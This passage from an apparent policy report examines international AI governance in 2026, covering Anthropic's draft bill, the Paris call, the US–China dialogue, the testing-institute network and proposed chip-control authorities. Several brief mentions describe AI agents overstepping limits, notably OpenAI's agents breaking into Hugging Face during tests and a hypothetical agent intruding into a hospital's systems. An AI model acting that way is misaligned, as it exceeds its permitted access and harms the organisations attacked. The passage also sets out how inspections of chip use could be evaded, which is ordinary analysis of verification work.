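On the other reading, large developers want rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In August 2026 he said that government tests before release would leave models waiting in a queue, like drivers at an American licensing office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes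 a related complaint that smaller developers made that month about rules the government was discussing privately with the largest companies.

The two readings differ on whether a developer would want to exempt small companies with much weaker models. A developer that feared careless rivals at the frontier would have no reason to burden these companies, while one that wanted to hold back newcomers would try to include them.

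So far, the evidence on exemptions mostly favours the first reading. Anthropic's June framework covers a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $200 million on research would be exempt. Fixed costs would still weigh most heavily on the smallest companies covered, as with the planned standards authority.

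Hot Air, however, relays a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what current frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If the final bill dropped the financial tests and kept the lower figure, it would cover many companies that are far from the frontier, and the accusation of capture would be much more convincing. If it kept both the tests and the lower figure, the lower figure would mainly affect large companies that train less powerful models.

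The waiting period would most hurt the company whose newest model was best at AI research, and a follower could use the time to catch up, so it is hard to explain as a way to protect a leader. Critics have accused Anthropic both of trying to preserve its lead and of forcing competitors to wait while it catches up. These accusations can't both be true, and which is closer to the truth depends on who is ahead when the law takes effect.

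A third motive, protecting developers from the government, may be as important as either of these. ARI says that by August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. A developer in that position already faces an authority that can stop its models, but that authority has no published rules, deadlines or appeal process. Anthropic's draft bill would replace this with a single department, a defined threshold and a judge, which would protect developers as well as the public.

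Under Lake's theory, this lowers the governance costs of accepting an authority, since the developer would give up freedom it had already partly lost. It would also explain why the draft bill made it so difficult to stop a model, but not the November proposal, which would let an agency intervene much earlier. If Anthropic writes those broader powers into its bill and keeps its exemptions for small companies, fear of careless rivals will be the better explanation. If the powers remain in an essay while the company's lobbyists keep circulating the narrower text, its critics will have a stronger case.

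## Cooperation between states: networks, declarations and proposed agencies

An American court could halt an American developer's model, but it has little power over a model in China. Governments that worry about models trained abroad therefore need agreements with other governments. So far they have agreed mainly to talk, run joint tests and warn each other, although researchers have proposed international bodies with much greater authority.

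### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed.

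The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary also took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their governments are not on that list. Accounts of Japan's position conflict, because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it as one of the first endorsers. Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

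Under the call, governments, developers and researchers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color says the tests will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which would make it much easier to compare companies.

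Governments themselves plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They will also consider a special mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents.

The text, reproduced in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), stresses the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

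A vaguer statement had attracted many more governments. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) published the list. The United States and Britain were not on it, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 summit was much larger and the 2026 call is still open to new signatories.

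### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when the United States proposes to limit any capability.

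The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal agreement on AI. American officials had nevertheless announced plans for a line for the two governments to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

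In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. But neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

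In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes what the channel would need. Each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would need technical staff to handle the warnings. The United States could meet the first condition with a reporting duty like the one in Anthropic's draft bill.

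Without those domestic duties, a hotline can shorten only the time between a government learning of an incident and telling other governments. If a company were as slow to discover and report an incident as OpenAI was in the Medicare case, its government would have nothing to pass on in the meantime.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early warning could persuade it to wait for more evidence. A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a real attack as an accident. A warning would therefore be more convincing if it came with logs that the other side could check, though those logs might reveal secrets about the model. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

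According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two sides therefore have no exact text to refer to if they later disagree about whether, for example, a human who approves a hundred targets a minute is taking part in the decisions.

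### The network of public testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the public bodies that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

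Members compare methods and take part in joint exercises. In one exercise, published in 2025, they tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Members also found that a language model could not reliably grade the answers without help from people who spoke the language. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

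These exercises suit a loose arrangement. Each institute can contribute something the others lack, such as fluent speakers of a language, and leaked results would do little harm because anyone can download the models. Tests of an unreleased model's ability to help build a weapon would be far more sensitive.

An institute that skips an exercise loses little except influence on the common methods. The network also cannot stop one member from acting against another's interests. The United States and Britain were both founding members, but if Politico's report is right, the White House asked two developers to withhold new models from the British institute for a time.

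### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system. Its main aim is to support development by widening access to AI and helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use it.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, found that by June 2026 the organisation had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. Nobody had specified who would pay for it or how it would make decisions, and it had no published duties for members.

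### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States signed in September 2024, and Canada followed in February 2025, joining 12 earlier signatories, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*. Signatories are bound by the treaty's rules only if they also ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

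A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights. It must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated and have a way to assess risks. Each state can apply the treaty's rules to private companies or choose other suitable measures for them. The treaty excludes national defence, and states can exempt activities that protect national security.

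States report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the treaty creates legal obligations but delegates little authority. It is the most binding of these arrangements, but it deals much more with rights than with catastrophic accidents, and at least one of the others focuses more on frontier safety.

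| Arrangement | What a member must do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paris call | Work on common tests, publish some results and improve warnings | Criticism |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing definite in public; both sides say they will talk and give warnings | Loss of trust, and perhaps no warning in return |
| Network of testing institutes | Nothing compulsory; members share methods and can join tests | Less influence on methods |
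| WAICO, as proposed | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| Council of Europe convention | Protect rights in the use of AI, provide remedies and report on progress | Pressure from other parties, or a case in its own courts if national law allows |

### What researchers have counted

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied the public documents of 15 prominent international arrangements. They recorded how each arrangement admits members and scored its formality from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, its own funds, a voting procedure and a clear definition of who belongs.

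They also scored each document 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasised certain principles. To summarise an arrangement's priorities, they added its scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its scores for rights and safety. WAICO's proposed design scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2.

| Arrangement | How it admits members | Priorities | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
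| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Seoul declaration | Club | −0.5 | 2 |
| Network of testing institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines membership open to all states, whatever their political values, with an agenda centred on development. Only China's 2023 initiative does, but it is a declaration rather than an organisation. They think WAICO could be the beginning of a second centre of AI governance, alongside the Western-led bodies that focus on rights and safety.

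The full results also suggest a trade-off between broad membership and formal organisation. The four arrangements that admit members on shared values average 3.5 for formality, compared with 2 for the four that are open to any state. But Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from each political bloc rather than a random sample, and two of the four open arrangements are China's new proposals. The other two, run by the UN and its agency UNESCO, both score 3.

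A score of 0 on the index of priorities is not quite neutral, because three of the five principles count as positive and only two as negative. A document that gave full weight to all five would score +1. Guey and colleagues also acknowledge that they coded WAICO from a founding statement and several others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

The formality score is a poor measure of authority because none of its five points depends on whether anyone can inspect or penalise a member. The G7's Hiroshima process scores 3 out of 5 even though it is a voluntary code. To test Lake's theory, a researcher would need to record who decides disputed cases and what a violator loses.

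Guey and colleagues summarise an earlier and much larger study by Geith and colleagues (2025), which coded more than a hundred institutions. It found that none stood above the others, that many were in Europe and that their functions overlapped a good deal.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) is a qualitative study of documents from the UN, the G7, NATO and other forums up to mid-2025. Natorski also observed some of the meetings. The documents share the ideas that AI begins a new era, is inevitable, and brings both great opportunities and serious risks. These ideas justify creating new frameworks, but they are vague enough for governments with very different aims to accept.

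Natorski also concludes that companies and civil society have not become the equals of states in this process, though the common phrase "multi-stakeholder governance" might suggest it. States still set the agenda, negotiate the terms and decide how to carry them out. The Paris call fits this finding only partly. Companies signed it alongside presidents and prime ministers, but only governments can turn its promises into law.

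Natorski also points out that although there are many forums, few states take part continuously in the most important ones. He cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, whose functions range from scientific advice to emergency response and the enforcement of restrictions.

### Three proposed authorities

Belfield develops three proposals that would give an international body or group of states real power. All of them depend on controlling the advanced chips that developers need to train frontier models.

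Belfield's first proposal is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that states have not diverted nuclear material from power stations to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. The AI agency would similarly promote research and share benefits while checking that each government properly regulated its own developers. Belfield thinks it could grow out of the network of testing institutes, beginning with joint evaluations and adding audits of data centres later.

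The second is a Secure Chips Agreement, which he compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gave every chip a unique identity. Later stages would add records of who had held each chip, random audits and security features in the chips.

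Chip supply gives this plan an advantage over the nuclear system it is modelled on. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the main nuclear export group controls. A few governments could therefore cut off advanced chips to a state that refused to cooperate.

The third proposal is a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would gradually take over frontier training, starting with a pilot, and concentrate the work in very secure facilities. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to a few companies or to one country. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

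| Proposal | Authority it would hold | How it would detect cheating | What a violator would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Set safeguards and certify national regulation | Reports on chip use, audits and inspections | Its certification |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Decide which states can import advanced chips | A chip registry, random audits and features in the chips | Access to new chips |
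| Joint allied project | Decide which frontier models its members train | Direct control of its own facilities; it would need other methods elsewhere | Its share in the project |

The joint project comes closest to the relationships in Lake's theory, because the United States would probably dominate it and its allies would give up some freedom in return for access. It would reduce competition among the members but could intensify the race with China, which might see the project as an attempt to win. A more drastic proposal from 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would avoid a race between projects by making one international body the only lawful developer of the most advanced AI. Every state capable of developing such AI would have to agree to stop doing so itself.

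### How inspectors could detect a secret training run

A frontier training run is hard to hide completely because it needs thousands of chips, a large building and a lot of electricity. For example, a state might secretly train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold that Belfield describes as an emerging standard. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would take about nine and a half months.

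If the state has a million registered chips and diverts those 10,000, inspectors could find out without visiting every building. They could choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. The chance that at least one would be missing is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Better algorithms would weaken this check. If the state could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, it would need to divert only 1,000 chips for the same period. An inspection of 300 would then have a 26% chance of finding a gap, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals become less attractive if algorithms improve a lot or developers learn to spread training over many sites.

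The state might instead leave the chips in place and use them for a forbidden run. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor would detect this by sending a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with undeclared work would reply late. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation, so a company could accept the test without revealing its methods. The auditor would still need an honest account of declared work to compare with the replies.

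Neither method finds a chip that was never in the registry, such as one that a state made itself or bought before the registry began. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they checked declared nuclear sites for years but uncovered the scale of the secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places.

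Counting chips also does not show how carefully a developer runs its models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests by a known company, so even a perfect chip registry would have shown nothing suspicious. To prevent such accidents, inspectors would need to examine safeguards and logs inside the companies. That is much more intrusive than counting chips, and a state would worry that foreign inspectors were there to spy.

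Even if detection were certain, violations could still go unpunished. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action. An AI agency that relied on the council could probably do nothing to the United States or China, which have the most advanced developers. Belfield's chip agreement avoids the veto because exporting states could stop deliveries by themselves, but nobody could impose that penalty on the exporters.

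### Whether one body should govern AI

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes, and finds arguments for and against a single international body to govern AI.

A central body can have enough political weight to influence powerful states, whereas a small specialised one may give way when its rules conflict with others, such as trade rules. A central body can also save money because governments do not have to send experts to a dozen forums, which matters most for poor countries with few diplomats. Natorski's finding that few states participate continuously suggests that states already struggle to keep up with the forums on AI.

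However, central bodies can be slow. The first round of talks under the main postwar trade agreement took months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with far more countries and subjects, took more than seven years. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. An old institution can also fail when its subject changes and its members cannot agree on how to adapt it.

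Strict rules also discourage states from joining, while lenient ones achieve little. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution about centralisation, since several smaller agreements can each balance strictness against membership differently. For example, a few states could adopt strict rules on training runs while nearly all states joined a warning system.

When there are many forums, a state can choose the one that suits it, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. A government that dislikes safety rules could join WAICO, claim to be cooperating and ignore the Paris call. But forum shopping also lets states leave a body that has stopped working. Separate institutions sometimes coordinate by themselves, as the Paris signatories are trying to do by building on the testing network.

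Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of a central body's design matter more than centralisation itself. A well-designed body with a coherent set of subjects could be valuable, but a bad one that states could not easily replace might be worse than many competing forums. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

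Six years later, the evidence is mixed. The testing institutes have developed common methods, and the Paris call gives them more work. But the purposes of the Western-led bodies and WAICO are diverging, and the United States and China work mostly outside both groups. Developments in 2026 also changed the argument about speed. If a dangerous model can spread in days, a forum that takes years to agree on a rule is a poor substitute for an authority that can act immediately. But giving such an authority rules that soon became obsolete would be just as dangerous.

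### Waiting for a crisis

Governments may accept a strong authority only after a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

Nuclear history partly supports him. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union admitted the accident publicly only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. At the time, IAEA members had only voluntary guidelines on warning each other of such accidents. By the end of September, states had adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

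The convention required states to warn others, but it created no authority that could punish a state for staying silent. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but gave no central body power over their weapons. A crisis can therefore lead states to agree quickly without creating much hierarchy.

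Fear can also lead governments to start talks before a disaster. According to the Los Angeles Times, Mythos' capabilities brought Washington back to the subject in 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the relationship may not support much more than the modest results of the September summit. A serious accident might change that, or it might lead the governments to blame each other and stop talking.

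Waiting for a catastrophe to prompt an agreement is a poor plan if the first one could be irreversible. Governments could prepare an agreement in advance, including inspection methods and a draft text, even if they would not sign it today. After a shock, they would have a better agreement to adopt than one officials could write in a few weeks.

### What middle powers could do with their markets

States without leading AI developers still have customers that those developers want. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify each country's regulation of AI. Participating states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting chips and other inputs to them. This would give countries a commercial reason to regulate their developers without a higher authority governing them.

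The EU's AI Act already applies part of this principle, because foreign developers must follow it to sell in Europe. Other middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and Britain, could adopt the same requirements, so that developers would have to meet them to sell in those markets too.

States would have much more leverage over a developer if they made up a larger share of its market. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and meeting a safety rule would cost it $2 billion. A country that accounts for 2% of its revenue could threaten a loss of only $1 billion, so the developer would rather leave that market than comply. A group of countries that accounts for 25% could threaten a loss of $12.5 billion, and the developer would comply. This example leaves out profit margins and the value of a lead over rivals. If the rule meant a long delay in frontier development, the developer might leave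 even the larger market.

The group would also have to resist pressure from Washington. Trump said at November's summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He could respond to market restrictions with tariffs or limits on access to American models and chips. A middle power whose hospitals and banks relied on those models would struggle to keep them out for long.

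Middle powers have other interests too. Shortly before it signed the Paris call, Canada announced that it would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, Global News reports. A government that part-owns a developer may hesitate over rules that would slow that developer down. Britain took part in the Paris meeting but was not among the first signatories. It prefers to offer other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. The British prime minister plans to give AI a prominent place in Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to Libnanews.

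Restrictions on market access cannot constrain a model that a foreign military uses or that a company runs only for its own research. They would affect ordinary commercial developers most and secret government projects least.

### Why high stakes have not produced a central authority

Even if AI could cause a catastrophe, states may not accept an authority to prevent one. Under Lake's rule, an authority's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if it makes cheating much less likely, and to do that it has to be able to detect cheating.

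In the earlier worked example, an authority reduced the probability of opportunism from 30% to 5%, at a governance cost of 50. Suppose that, with weak verification, it reduces the probability only to 25%. The authority is then better than a voluntary arrangement only if the damage from opportunism exceeds 900. But at that level both are much worse than acting alone, because the authority loses all its value when the damage reaches 200, and the voluntary arrangement when it reaches about 317. With poor verification, states would therefore move from a pledge to no cooperation as the stakes rose, and would never choose an authority.

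This makes technical work on verification unusually important, because that work could change which agreements states will consider. This also helps explain why states have adopted arrangements on warnings, methods and open models, where a state would gain little by cheating.

Rivalry increases the damage that each side expects if the other secretly breaks a joint pause. Bessent argues that American developers need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who believes this will see a secret breach as a threat to national security and will demand very strong evidence before agreeing to a pause. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States.

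Unequal capability makes it hard to find terms that suit both the United States and China. McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, so China would want compensation. An agreement that let China catch up first would require the United States to give up its advantage. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a follower very close to the leader keeps racing.

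Winning China's consent would therefore require a large concession, and the obvious one is access to chips. Belfield's plan offers such access in return for inspection, but the United States has been restricting it. On 16 November, days before Bessent described the agreement on military AI, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. To offer China chips in exchange for its consent, the United States would have to reverse a policy that it considers essential to its security.

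The offer is also losing value. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own supply. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If so, access to better chips is still valuable to China, but each improvement in its own chips makes the offer less attractive and an international registry less complete.

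Countries far from the frontier would ask for different things. Guey and colleagues scored 15 arrangements on their attention to the gap between rich and poor countries. Six of the eight Western-led arrangements scored zero and none received the top score, while six of the other seven did. A poor country that expects to gain little from safety inspections may prefer an organisation that promises training and equipment. To win its support, an international agency would have to pay for both as well as for inspectors. This is one reason Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to share benefits.
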